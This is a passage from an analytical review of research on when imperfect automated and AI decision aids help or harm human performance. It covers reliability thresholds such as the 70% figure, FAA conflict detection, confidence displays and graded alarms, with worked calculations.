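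Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, apply the idea to yes-or-no decisions and add a measure of trust, β. It equals 1 when people make no adjustment for trust, is below 1 when they discount the aid's evidence and is above 1 when they exaggerate it. For people who completely neglect the overlap, the model predicts harm when two conditions both hold:

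- λ > 1 − β/2
- d′(aid)² < [(β + 2λ − 2) / β] × d′(person)²

When β is 1, the first condition again requires an overlap of more than one half. The second requires the aid to be weak compared with the person. Lower trust makes harm less likely: someone who gives the aid half its proper weight, for example, is harmed only if the overlap is above 75%. Distrust can therefore partly protect people who count evidence twice, which is a reason not to treat distrust simply as an error to correct.

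In the earlier example, where d′ is 1.5 for the person and 1.0 for the aid, the aid does harm when β is 1 if the person already has more than about 72% of its clues. But even if they have all of them, accuracy falls only from 77% to 76%. A calculation from Kong and colleagues' formula shows that, for any pair of sensitivities, double-counting at this level of trust can't lower accuracy by more than about 1.4 percentage points. The damage is larger when people also trust the aid too much. If the person in the example gave the aid three times its proper weight, accuracy would be about 78% with no overlap and 74% with complete overlap.

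Double-counting is therefore a poor explanation for the large losses in the earlier experiments. It probably played no part in them, because the experimenters decided when the aids would be wrong. Bartlett and McCarley's computer likewise generated the aid's evidence separately from the pattern of dots, so participants were right to treat it as independent. In real use, though, an aid and its user may rely on the same evidence. The Smart Icing System would have judged the ice from the way the aircraft was flying, which the pilot also feels through the controls. Something that misled the system might then have misled the pilot too, in which case the pilot would have caught fewer of the system's errors than in an experiment that scheduled them.

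Amin and colleagues present no data, so experiments are needed to test whether people neglect overlap with an aid. Kong and colleagues looked for the effect in an existing set of 2,199 decisions by 315 online workers. The workers answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a response from one of two language models and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Like Bartlett and McCarley's participants, they gave the advice too little weight, in this case only about a quarter of what it deserved. The estimated overlap was about 7% for one language model and 13% for the other, far below the level at which the theory predicts harm.

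The data also showed that the workers did not ignore the overlap completely, but not how well they allowed for it. The workers had to answer before they saw the advice, so they had already examined the question themselves. Pilots who act on an aid's first diagnosis may not have done so.

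## How reliable must an aid be before it helps?

The usual answer is that an aid must be about 70% reliable. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled experiments and estimated the reliability at which people with an aid did neither better nor worse than people without one. The figure is a fair summary of the experiments they had, but only a handful of those experiments found any harm, and researchers had not counted reliability the same way in all of them.

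### Where the 70% figure comes from

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, describe the analysis in detail because they later repeated it for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Wickens and Dixon included an experiment only if it met four conditions:

- users could see all the raw data, and the aid had no information that they lacked;
- the experiment compared an imperfect aid with no aid;
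- the published account gave enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability;
- users had met the aid's errors in training, or at least knew that it made some.

Because of the first and last conditions, the result does not apply to an aid that detects something its users can't see, which could be worth having at a lower reliability. It also does not apply to users who think their aid is infallible, who may need a more reliable one.

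The search produced 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance. Schuler says they came from 20 studies, but Rein and colleagues count 16. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. In a few cases where a study had tested several aids, they gave an aid 2 if it was significantly better than one that already scored 1, or −2 if it was significantly worse than one that already scored −1. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

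That interval describes only the uncertainty about where the average line crosses zero, not how much the break-even reliability varies from one task to another. According to Schuler, reliability accounted for 41% of the variation in the scores, so more than half came from something else.

The scoring also loses information, because whether a difference is significant depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. In the gauge experiment with students, the miss-prone alert worsened one measure by a standard deviation, but the groups were so small that the difference was not significant and would score 0. An aid in a simple detection task improved performance by less than half a standard deviation, but that difference was significant and would score 1.

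According to Schuler, Wickens and Dixon also found that people compensated for a poor aid in ways that protected their concurrent task. Pilots in the UAV simulator similarly kept up their flying and target reports while missing system failures. A study that measures only the most important task could therefore make a poor aid look harmless.

Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold slightly higher, at about 75% or a d′ of 1.35. They add that people may keep depending on an aid below this level even when they would do better to ignore it. Their figure is not independent evidence, since one of the two sources they cite for it is the same synthesis. A reliability of 75% is equivalent to a d′ of 1.35 only for a detector that catches 75% of events and gives false alarms on 25% of non-events.

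### The FAA's attempt to set a standard

Air traffic controllers in the United States had a program called Conflict Probe, which predicted up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft would come too close. In 2012 its warnings appeared on only one of the two workstations in a control position. A busy controller working alone would seldom look at that workstation, so the FAA considered adding the warnings to the radar display. But controllers generally thought the program gave too many false alarms, and the FAA wanted to know how accurate the program had to be before it would help.

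Rein and colleagues kept nine of the studies that Wickens and Dixon had used and added three, which gave them 34 comparisons. In place of the scores from −2 to 2, they calculated an effect size for each comparison: the difference between average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation of performance. A positive effect means that the aid helped. The line that best fitted the data was

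effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

It crosses zero at 65%. Each additional 10 percentage points of reliability raises the expected effect by about 0.7 standard deviations.

The fit was poor, with reliability accounting for only 24% of the variation. This fell to 13% when the researchers removed two extremely large benefits from a single visual search experiment. To estimate the uncertainty in the crossing point, they drew random samples from the 34 comparisons a million times and fitted a new line to each. The 95% interval ran from 39% to 72%. This interval may be too narrow, because comparisons from one experiment often share participants and an apparatus. Sampling whole studies instead of single comparisons would probably have given a wider range.

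Harmful aids were rare in both analyses. Of the 16 studies that Rein and colleagues attribute to Wickens and Dixon, only five found any significant harm from having an aid. Rein and colleagues dropped three of the five because those studies did not compare the aid directly with a baseline. In the new set, all nine negative effects came from two studies, the first UAV experiments with unreliable alerts and the gauge experiment. The same research group ran both, on similar tasks.

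Without those two studies there would be no crossing point. Unreliable aids could still be harmful elsewhere, since none of the other ten studies tested an aid below 67%. No study in the set tested one below 60%, so the lower end of the interval, 39%, is far below the tested range.

### The same detector can be 96% or 19% reliable

Rein and colleagues also applied the 65% criterion to Conflict Probe. Controllers resolve most conflicts before they occur, so engineers had shifted the times of recorded flights around Washington to create some. They counted each pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other as a case, which gave about 17,000 cases. A conflict was a pair that came within five miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

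The best version of the program was right in 96% of these cases, well above the criterion. But most of its successes were correct rejections of pairs that no controller would have worried about. When Rein and colleagues left out the correct rejections, the best score was 19%, well below the criterion. The Chicago data gave 95% with correct rejections and 24% without them.

The same problem affects the threshold, which Rein and colleagues acknowledge mixes the two ways of counting. Some of the pooled studies reported no correct rejections, while in others correct rejections made up as much as 95% of cases.

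To see how much this matters, one can recalculate the reliability of several aids without correct rejections. For each hit, an aid with hit rate H makes 1/H − 1 misses. If a share V of its alarms are true, it also makes 1/V − 1 false alarms for each hit. Its reliability without correct rejections is then

1 / (1/H + 1/V − 1)

The third column below comes from this formula, and the other figures are from Rein and colleagues.

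| Task and aid | Reliability in the FAA analysis | Without correct rejections | Effects, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detection | 95% | 25% | +0.43, +0.50 |
| Visual search | 75% | 21% | +1.02, +1.84 |
| Baggage screening | 78% | 45% | +0.61 to +2.46 |
| Gauge, false-alarm-prone alert | 60% | 56% | −2.23, −2.37 |
| Gauge, miss-prone alert | 60% | 20% | −1.01, +0.37 |
| UAV, less reliable alarms | 64% | 64% | −0.78 to −0.42 |
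| UAV, more reliable alarm | 80% | 80% | −0.33, −0.02 |

The UAV figures don't change, because they never included correct rejections. The three aids that helped look more reliable than most of the harmful ones in the second column, but less reliable than all but one of them in the third. A threshold estimated from the second column therefore depends partly on whether the researchers counted correct rejections, though this doesn't mean that unreliable aids are better.

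### Why percent correct depends on how often events occur

Even if everyone counted correct rejections, percent correct would still be a poor basis for a rule. If a share b of cases are real events, then

reliability = b × hit rate + (1 − b) × correct rejection rate

When events are rare, b is close to zero and the hit rate hardly affects reliability. If events make up 1% of cases, a detector that never sounds has a hit rate of 0% and a correct rejection rate of 100%, so it is 99% reliable but useless. A detector that catches every event but gives false alarms on 35% of non-events is about 65% reliable. A designer who followed the 70% rule would accept the silent detector and reject the one that catches every event.

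Something close to this happened in the simple detection task. The aid was 95% reliable, but it caught only 40% of events and only 40% of its alarms were true. Those figures imply that events made up about 4% of cases, so an aid that never sounded would have been right about 96% of the time. People still did significantly better with the real aid than without it.

An aid's percent correct can also change relatively little while the share of its alarms that are true changes greatly. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, that share ranged from 10% to 90%, but the detector settings Schuler reports imply that percent correct rose only from about 61% to 76%.

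One way to rule out a detector that never sounds is to require good performance on events and non-events separately. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) defines an algorithm as reliable if it is right more than half the time when the condition is present and more than half the time when it is absent. This standard is low, but a silent detector fails it because it misses every event.

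A d′ threshold, such as the 1.35 that Wickens and Colcombe give, also excludes the silent detector and does not depend on how common events are, but it predicts harm no better. The visual search aid had a d′ of about 1.35 and improved performance by one to two standard deviations. The false-alarm-prone gauge alert had a slightly higher d′, about 1.4, and worsened performance by more than two standard deviations.

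Rein and colleagues looked for a better predictor of an aid's benefit among the other measures. Neither the hit rate nor the share of alarms that were true was reliably related to the benefit. The relationship with the false alarm rate depended on four extreme results. Aids with more false alarms helped less when the researchers included those results (p = 0.06) and more when they removed them (p = 0.08). These measures may still matter within a single task, but the pooled data can't show it.

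### Harm appeared only when people had more than one task

In 19 of the 34 comparisons, participants did only the task that the aid supported. All 19 showed a benefit, with aids between 67% and 98% reliable. In the other 15, participants did several tasks at once. Nine of these showed harm, four showed a benefit and two showed no effect.

The difference remains among aids of similar reliability. For aids that were 64% to 80% reliable, the average effect was +1.7 standard deviations when people had one task and −0.1 when they had several. The size of this gap is uncertain because these are simple averages of the published effects, and the harmful effects all come from one research group. But in this range, whether users had other tasks would have predicted harm better than the aid's exact reliability.

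People who did a single task were also often novices on unfamiliar material, who probably had more room to improve. Rein and colleagues warn that experienced air traffic controllers already perform so well that even an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time might hinder them. The one air traffic experiment in their set does not support this, though it tested only two aids. Certified controllers gained almost nothing from an aid that missed a third of conflicts (an effect of 0.07). They gained moderately (0.49) from one that caught every conflict but gave false alarms a quarter of the times it sounded.

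### Estimates from single tasks

Pooling different tasks may average break-even points that are far apart. The stall rates in the icing experiment imply a break-even reliability of about 83%, but an aid that was 60% reliable improved UAV pilots' difficult search for military targets. In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, even the alarm that was about 69% reliable improved monitoring, so any break-even point for that task was lower.

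The eye-tracking study of UAV pilots is tempting material for another estimate. A straight line between the shares of failures detected at busy moments with the false-alarm-prone alarm (42%) and the perfect alarm (100%) reaches the unaided level of 92% at

60% + 40% × (92 − 42) / (100 − 42) ≈ 94%

The same calculation for the miss-prone alarm, whose users detected 58%, gives about 92%, which would be a much stricter standard than 70%. But the calculation gives very different answers for the same pilots at the same moments if it uses response time instead of detection.

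| Implied break-even reliability | False-alarm-prone alarm | Miss-prone alarm |
|---|---|---|
| From failures detected | 94% | 92% |
| From response time | 86% | 73% |

Neither imperfect alarm worsened the response to failures at quiet moments, so those results provide no evidence of a break-even point above 60%.

The starting figure of 60% from Wickens and colleagues is also doubtful. With the recounted reliabilities of 69% and 64%, the estimates based on detection rise to about 96% and 93%. Counting every quiet half-minute of flight as a correct rejection would put the break-even point above 99%. The small groups make the estimates even less certain. If one more unaided pilot had missed every failure at busy moments, the estimates would have fallen to about 85% and 80%.

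Even with precise measurements, two points could not locate a threshold, because many curves pass through both. Performance might drop sharply once an alarm makes even a few errors, because pilots can no longer ignore the gauges, and then level off as reliability falls further. The break-even point would then be close to 100%. Or pilots might forgive occasional errors, and performance might stay high until reliability fell to 70%, then collapse. The perfect alarm is an especially poor end point for a straight line, because the researchers had told its users that it was perfect. This gave those pilots a reason never to check the gauges, which users of a 95% reliable alarm would not have.

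The first UAV experiments with unreliable alerts included two imperfect reliability levels, 64% and 80%. The average effects that Rein and colleagues list for these levels are −0.58 and −0.18, and a line through them reaches zero, the break-even point, at about 87%. That estimate lies beyond both tested levels, and the two effects at 80% were small and not significant, so this is weak evidence that the break-even point for busy UAV pilots was above 70%.

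Schuler reports that in a 2021 experiment by Bartlett and McCarley, participants made yes-or-no judgments alone and with aids whose reliability ranged from 60% to 96%. The most reliable aid improved their ability to tell events from non-events. But they had no other task, so the result can't show how reliable an aid must be for people who are also flying or driving.

### How the person's accuracy changes the answer

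*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula that shows why one number can't fit every task. It applies to decisions with two possible answers, where the person's errors and the aid's are independent. The person forms an answer and then sees the advice. Let H be the person's accuracy alone and p the aid's. When the two disagree, one of them is right. Let g be the chance that people who are wrong accept correct advice, and f the chance that people who are right accept wrong advice. Average accuracy is then the sum of three terms:

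- both are right: H × p
- the person is right, the aid is wrong and the person rejects its advice: H × (1 − p) × (1 − f)
- the person is wrong, the aid is right and the person accepts its advice: (1 − H) × p × g

Subtracting H gives the change from working alone. The aid helps if the mistakes it corrects outnumber the right answers it spoils:

(1 − H) × p × g > H × (1 − p) × f

Rearranged, this gives the break-even point as odds:

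p / (1 − p) = [H / (1 − H)] × (f / g)

This is the earlier break-even formula, with the user's accuracy after right and wrong advice broken down into its causes. The table gives the reliability at which the user does equally well with and without the aid.

| Accuracy alone | Can't tell good advice from bad (f = g) | Half as likely to accept wrong advice as right | A quarter as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
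| 60% | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 69% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 83% |

An aid has to be at least as accurate as the people using it if they can't tell when it is wrong, but a less accurate aid may help people who can. Entries below 50% mean that any aid better than chance would help. A threshold near 70% would fit people who are right 80% of the time and moderately good at spotting wrong advice, or people who are right 90% of the time and very good at spotting it.

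An aid's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether it helps. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) considers the accuracy of each team member, how far their errors coincide, and how well each one's confidence tracks whether the answer is right. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

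These calculations leave out the time and attention that an aid takes from other work, so the true break-even point for a busy pilot is likely to be higher than in the table.

### When people start to check

A third analysis, in which Schuler pooled 22 studies, also produced a figure near 70%, but it describes how people responded to the aid, not how their performance compared with a baseline. Schuler fitted one line to how often people followed an alarm without checking and another to how often they checked the raw data. The lines crossed where about 70% of alarms were true. For silences, they crossed where about 60% were correct.

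Schuler notes that this is close to the threshold that Wickens and Dixon found, and suggests that people check at about the right times. The match may be a coincidence, because his 70% is the share of alarms that are true, while theirs is the share of all cases in which the aid is right. These can differ greatly for the same aid, as they did for the conflict detector. The lines also come from largely different experiments, since 12 articles supplied the rates of following alarms blindly and only three supplied the rates of checking them.

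If people started checking an aid's advice at the reliability level where following it blindly became harmful, any harm below that level would come mainly from the checking rather than from bad advice. That fits the students with the false-alarm-prone gauge alert, who were slow and tracked badly. It doesn't explain the icing experiment, where pilots who received wrong advice stalled on nearly nine approaches in ten.

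### The case for 70% as a warning level

Despite these objections, a rough figure is useful for deciding which designs to test first. In the FAA analysis, all four statistically significant losses came from aids listed at 60% or 64% reliability. Among aids listed at 70% or more, the largest loss was a third of a standard deviation. An aid below 70% is therefore a reasonable candidate for close testing, at least if its users have other work, can see the raw data and perform well without the aid.

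The agreement between the two analyses, at 70% and 65%, supports this use, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because they share nine studies. A reliability above 70% is also not enough reason to trust an untested aid. The icing estimate of 83% suggests that an aid can be well above 70% reliable and still do harm on average, particularly when following wrong advice makes the situation worse.

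### What a designer should measure

Evaluators should first measure how well the intended users perform with the aid's other features but without its advice. Lehner and colleagues point out that most evaluations test a decision aid as a whole, although part of its value may come from the way it displays information. If a new icing system also shows the airflow over the wing more clearly, the display might improve pilots' performance while the diagnosis worsens it. Detecting this would require a group that has the display but not the diagnosis.

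Next comes the effect of each of the aid's four outcomes, in conditions as busy as the real job. For each one, the designer compares aided with unaided performance on the same kind of case, including performance on concurrent tasks. A single unit has to cover all of them, such as expected cost. If h is the aid's hit rate, f is now its false alarm rate and b is the share of cases that are real events, the average change from working alone is

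b × h × (change on hits) + b × (1 − h) × (change on misses) + (1 − b) × f × (change on false alarms) + (1 − b) × (1 − f) × (change on correct rejections)

In an invented example, a hit adds 20 points compared with unaided work, a miss subtracts 30, a false alarm subtracts 5, and a correct rejection adds 0.2 by freeing a little attention. The aid catches 90% of events and gives false alarms on 10% of non-events, so it is 90% reliable however common events are. In a laboratory where half the cases are events, the aid raises the score by about 7.3 points per case. In actual use, where one case in 100 is an event, it lowers the score by about 0.17 points per case, because there are 11 false alarms for every hit.

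The designer therefore needs to know how often events occur in service. That means deciding what counts as a case, which the people who do the job can judge best. Rein and colleagues recommended asking controllers which pairs of aircraft were close enough to matter. A correct silence should count in the aid's favour only if the controller learns something from it. They also thought that controllers might want to hear about some of the program's "false" alarms, because the aircraft could still come into conflict.

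Because users adapt to the aid they have, a test also needs at least one level of reliability on each side of the suspected break-even point, and enough time for people to learn how well each aid works. Schuler describes a simulated vessel-identification task in which Hutchinson and colleagues gave people an aid that was either 60% or 90% reliable. People tended to use the aid too little at first and adjusted slowly, so a break-even point measured in the first hour of use may not hold after a month.

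## Which designs limit the harm of wrong advice?

A designer who can't make an aid more reliable may still be able to change how people use it. In the earlier formula, f is the chance that people who are right accept wrong advice, and g is the chance that people who are wrong accept correct advice. A design change lowers the aid's break-even reliability only if it reduces f by a larger proportion than g.

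Suppose people get 80% of cases right alone, g is 60% and f is 40%. The break-even reliability is then about 73%. An aid that is right 85% of the time raises their accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, and one that is right 60% of the time lowers it by 5.6. Now suppose a warning label makes people half as likely to accept any advice, whether right or wrong. The label prevents half the mistakes that wrong advice would have caused, but it also halves the benefit of the better aid, and the break-even point stays at 73%. To lower that point, a design has to make people more selective about which advice they accept.

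A test of a remedy needs separate scores for cases with wrong advice, cases with right advice, and a group or condition without the aid. Few experiments on remedies report all three.

### Informing or recommending

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, compared two kinds of aid for identifying aircraft, one that supplied status information and one that recommended a decision. Unreliable recommendations hurt performance more than unreliable status information did, and Sarter and Schroeder later found the same pattern with icing. Participants had no concurrent task, so the demands of other work on their attention can't explain the difference.

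In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), participants chose how to engage military targets with an aid that either organised the information or recommended a decision. Reliable aids made them faster than they were with no aid. When the aid was right most of the time, its occasional errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended decisions than if it organised information, but errors by a less reliable aid reduced accuracy in both cases.

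One explanation is that people check an aid's recommendations less as they find it reliable, while status information still requires some thought, however accurate it is. If so, a status display protects people from wrong advice most when the aid is already quite reliable. It helps users of a poor aid less, because they learn to be careful even with recommendations.

### What more automation did across 18 experiments

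A meta-analysis published in 2014 put the choice between informing and recommending on a longer scale. It divides the work that automation can take over into four stages:

- gathering information, such as an alert that a patient's symptoms are abnormal;
- analysing it, such as a diagnosis;
- choosing an action, such as a recommended treatment;
- carrying the action out, as an automatic infusion pump does.

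An aid has a higher degree of automation if it reaches a later stage or does more of the work within a stage. A status display stops at the second stage and a command display reaches the third.

The researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated differences that were not significant as ties. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It is +1 if the measured outcome rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

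| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Concurrent tasks, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | 11 | −0.29 |
| Main task after the automation stopped working | 9 | −0.34 |

While the automation worked, more of it improved performance on the main task in 12 of 16 experiments. More automation reduced workload in six experiments, made no difference in four and increased it in two, and the average reduction was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.056). When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been given more of it tended to do worse. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further.

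Both correlations were stronger in the six experiments that compared aids for analysing information with aids for choosing an action. The average tau was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The researchers concluded that people should keep some role in choosing the action wherever a failure would be serious. They suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation and are better prepared to take over.

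The −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Their scores were −0.82 and −1, and the same research group ran both. The average for the other seven experiments that measured performance after a breakdown is about −0.17. Tau also measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large, so a small but significant loss counts as much as a large one.

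The breakdowns in the meta-analysis also differed from the icing failures. In a breakdown, the automation stopped and people knew they were on their own, whereas the icing pilots saw a confident but mistaken diagnosis. The researchers counted accepting wrong advice as a sign of lost awareness. For awareness, the average tau was −0.29, and four of the 11 experiments found no effect. The experiments on aircraft identification, military targets and icing did test wrong recommendations, but the breakdown figures did not include them. The case for status displays therefore rests more on those three experiments than on the meta-analysis.

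The meta-analysis gives better evidence of how much worse people do with a status display when the aid is right. The correlation (tau) between degree of automation and performance on the main task was +0.71 in the experiment on aircraft identification, +0.84 in the one on military targets and +1 in the icing experiment. Part of each correlation may reflect just the gap between having an aid and having none, because the researchers counted unaided work as the lowest degree of automation. But the +1 in the icing experiment means that pilots did better with the command display than with the status display when the information was correct. A designer who replaces recommendations with status information should expect users to do somewhat worse in most cases, when the aid is right, in exchange for protection in the few cases when it is wrong.

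The researchers also found no middle setting that gave the benefits without the risk. None of the other features they examined, including users' expertise, the clarity of the display and the number of concurrent tasks, made a visible difference to the trade-off. The result for concurrent tasks is surprising, because in the FAA's analysis only people with several tasks did worse with an aid than without one. But only four of the 18 experiments gave participants a single task, too few to rule out a difference.

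### Air traffic control results that do not fit

*Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* tested an imperfect aid that told air traffic controllers how to separate aircraft, which should do harm if recommendations are always the riskier choice. Half of the 24 participants worked in medium traffic and half in heavy traffic. Each worked with no aid, with a reliable aid, and with two versions of an unreliable aid that differed in how much time participants had before a secondary conflict between aircraft.

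Participants performed better and had a lower workload with the aid than without it, even when it was unreliable, in both medium and heavy traffic. They were no less aware of the situation. They trusted the unreliable versions less but depended on them just as much, and their performance did not suffer as a result. Because each participant also worked without the aid, this is good evidence that claim (b), that people do worse on average, is false for this aid. It is weaker evidence about claim (a), because the averages don't separate the occasions when the advice was wrong from those when it was right.

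Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found a less favourable result with a conflict-detection aid. When the aid was reliable, controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did by hand. When it was imperfect, their performance on the main task fell significantly, and they felt more confident about working without it than they had when it was reliable. Misses tended to do more damage than false alarms, but the difference was marginal.

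An imperfect aid that recommended actions improved performance, while an imperfect aid for an earlier stage of the same job worsened it. The two experiments differed in too many ways to show that recommending is safer in air traffic control, but they do show that knowing the stage of automation isn't enough to predict whether an aid will do harm. An aid that proposes a way to separate two aircraft spares the controller a difficult problem, and the controller may be able to see on the display whether the proposal would create a new conflict. A pilot in icing conditions can't preview the effect of pushing the control column the wrong way.

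### Showing how confident the aid is

A user who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time does not know when to believe it. In another icing experiment, McGuirl and Sarter tested whether pilots would do better if they knew the aid's confidence in each diagnosis. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural network aid. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other also had a display showing the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

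Pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls than pilots without it. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. Reversing is especially useful because the recoveries for wing and tailplane stalls are opposites, so a pilot who has tried the wrong one can switch to the other. Pilots with the display also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

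Both groups had the aid, so the experiment can't show whether pilots with the confidence display did better than pilots with no aid. The unaided pilots in the original experiment aren't a fair comparison, because they were commercial pilots flying a different set of approaches. The reversals suggest that the display helped mainly when the diagnosis was wrong, but the reduction in stalls was measured across right and wrong diagnoses together. The display may also have reduced stalls in two ways, by showing pilots which diagnoses to doubt and by reminding them throughout the flight, through its changing values, that the aid could be wrong. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving a third group a display whose confidence values were unrelated to the aid's accuracy.

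A calculation with the stall rates from the original icing experiment shows how much a confidence display could reduce stalls in principle. In that experiment, pilots stalled on about 18% of approaches when the aid was right, 89% when it was wrong and 30% when they had no aid. As an invented example, suppose an aid displays high confidence for half its diagnoses and is right in 90% of those, but in only 50% of the rest. Its overall reliability is still 70%. If pilots who disregard a diagnosis stall as often as unaided pilots, the average stall rates are as follows.

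| How pilots use the aid | Average stall rate |
|---|---|
| Accept every diagnosis | 39% |
| Ignore the aid | 30% |
| Accept only the confident diagnoses | 28% |
| Accept only the confident diagnoses, when confidence is unrelated to accuracy | 35% |

The aid's break-even reliability was about 83%. Its confident diagnoses are more reliable than that, and the others are far less reliable. A pilot who accepts only the confident ones can gain from an aid that would do harm if accepted every time. But the gain over having no aid is only two points, and it disappears if the aid's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. The calculation also assumes that pilots can disregard a diagnosis they have just read and lose no time doing so.

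### When users make no use of confidence

The benefit has not carried over to every task. In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, Price (2012) tested confidence displays in the task of choosing a prescription drug plan from many options. An aid recommended a plan and showed its confidence in one of several forms, including numbers, bars, pie charts, colours, verbal categories and cartoon-like faces. The first experiment measured how much attention each form demanded. In the second, participants decided whether to accept the recommendation and received feedback after every decision.

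No form of confidence display changed how much participants trusted the aid, as measured by what they said or what they did. Participants with a display also performed no better than those who had the same aid without one. Price suspects that participants may have been going by the aid's general reliability, which they could have learned from the feedback. The comparison did not include people without an aid, so it can't show whether having the aid was better than having none.

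Price distinguishes two kinds of difficult task. In some, people lack information, and more of it can help. In others, they already have more than they can process, and an extra number adds to the load. Comparing drug plans is the second kind, because people have to weigh many features of many plans. Diagnosing ice on a tailplane is closer to the first, since pilots often can't see the tailplane. This would explain why confidence information helped the pilots and not the shoppers, although the pilots were busy too, and they differed from the shoppers in expertise and in what was at stake.

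Bartlett and McCarley's participants also benefited no more from an aid that showed the strength of its evidence than from one that gave only a verdict, even though they had a single task and unlimited time. Installing a confidence display without testing it is therefore risky. Price adds that accurate confidence estimates are difficult to produce, and recommends that designers first compare the aid with and without the display.

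### Transparency and advice on request

A transparent aid shows users more of how it reached its conclusion. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) cites an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2025) in which greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately. Feedback designed to calibrate their trust added little further improvement. This measure of accuracy counts both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so it can rise through either one. It also doesn't measure how people would have done without the aid.

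Another remedy is to withhold advice until the user asks for it. Liu, Nair and colleagues (2025) found that misleading advice influenced people less when they had requested it than when it arrived unasked. This reduces errors on the cases that matter for claim (a). But a design can achieve that reduction simply by showing people less advice, including less correct advice. A designer therefore also needs to know how much performance people lose on the cases where the advice would have helped.

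Training people to judge themselves more accurately may not be enough either. In one of the data sets that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial on logical reasoning made participants better at assessing their own performance, but their performance on the task under challenge stayed about the same. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots both judged the aid more precisely and stalled less. The results may differ because the pilots' display showed them, at the moment they had to act, which diagnosis to doubt.

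### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who commit to an answer before seeing the aid's have at least looked at the evidence, and they have a reason to look again if the two answers differ. Deciding first is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), whom Liu cites, found that such methods can reduce overreliance on AI.

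Asking people to answer before they see the advice does not eliminate the harm of wrong advice. Liu's reanalysis covers five public data sets with 1,074 participants in all. In the art and dermatology data sets, participants gave an initial judgment, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final judgment. When the advice was misleading, their final judgments were less accurate than their initial ones. The dermatology participants were professionals, so expertise and an earlier answer together were not enough to protect them.

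For an evaluator, the first judgment has a further use. Liu takes the cases where the advice was wrong and subtracts accuracy before the advice from accuracy after it:

change due to wrong advice = final accuracy − initial accuracy

If, on cases where the advice was wrong, participants were right 70% of the time before seeing it and 55% afterward, the advice lowered their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Case difficulty can't explain this drop, even if the aid's errors cluster in hard cases, because both scores come from the same people on the same cases. First judgments are an imperfect unaided baseline, though, because people who expect advice may put less effort into their first answer, and people who work alone don't spend time on a second.

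The art data also show that participants who kept more of their accuracy when the AI was wrong tended to do worse on other cases when it was right. This is a correlation across participants, not an effect of an interface, so it doesn't prove that a design that protects people from wrong advice must reduce the benefit of right advice. But we would expect this correlation if the resistant participants were suspicious of all advice, as in the example where f and g both fell by half. Liu therefore argues that a test should report performance both when the advice is right and when it is wrong, because otherwise someone who rejects all advice would look resilient.

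These comparisons don't show how much deciding first helps, because everyone in the art and dermatology data made an initial judgment. A direct test would randomly assign people to see the advice at once, decide before seeing it, or work without it. The online workers in Kong and colleagues' data also answered first, and advice still improved their accuracy considerably, so people who decide first can still benefit greatly from good advice.

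Deciding before seeing the aid's advice suits a radiologist or an art student better than a pilot with a failure alarm. Pilots who had to check the gauges first would be doing the work the alarm was meant to save them, and their other tasks would suffer. In a stall close to the ground, they would not have time to make two judgments. Deciding first therefore works mainly where people have already set aside time to examine each case.

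### Graded alarms

A remedy for unreliable alarms must not add to the user's work on every case. An ordinary alarm has one threshold, while a graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, has two or more. A graded alarm gives a strong warning when the evidence is strong, a weaker one when the evidence is only suggestive, and none otherwise.

Suppose Schuler's example detector, which has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, also had a second, higher threshold. It would give a weak warning when the evidence passed only the existing threshold, and a strong warning when the evidence also passed the higher one. If 5% of non-events reach the higher threshold, and the evidence follows the bell curves assumed in calculating d′, about 29% of events reach it. The table compares this design with the original.

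| | 40 events in 100 cases | 5 events in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm: number of alarms | 56 | 42 |
| Ordinary alarm: share true | 57% | 10% |
| Strong warning: number of warnings | 15 | 6 |
| Strong warning: share true | 80% | 23% |
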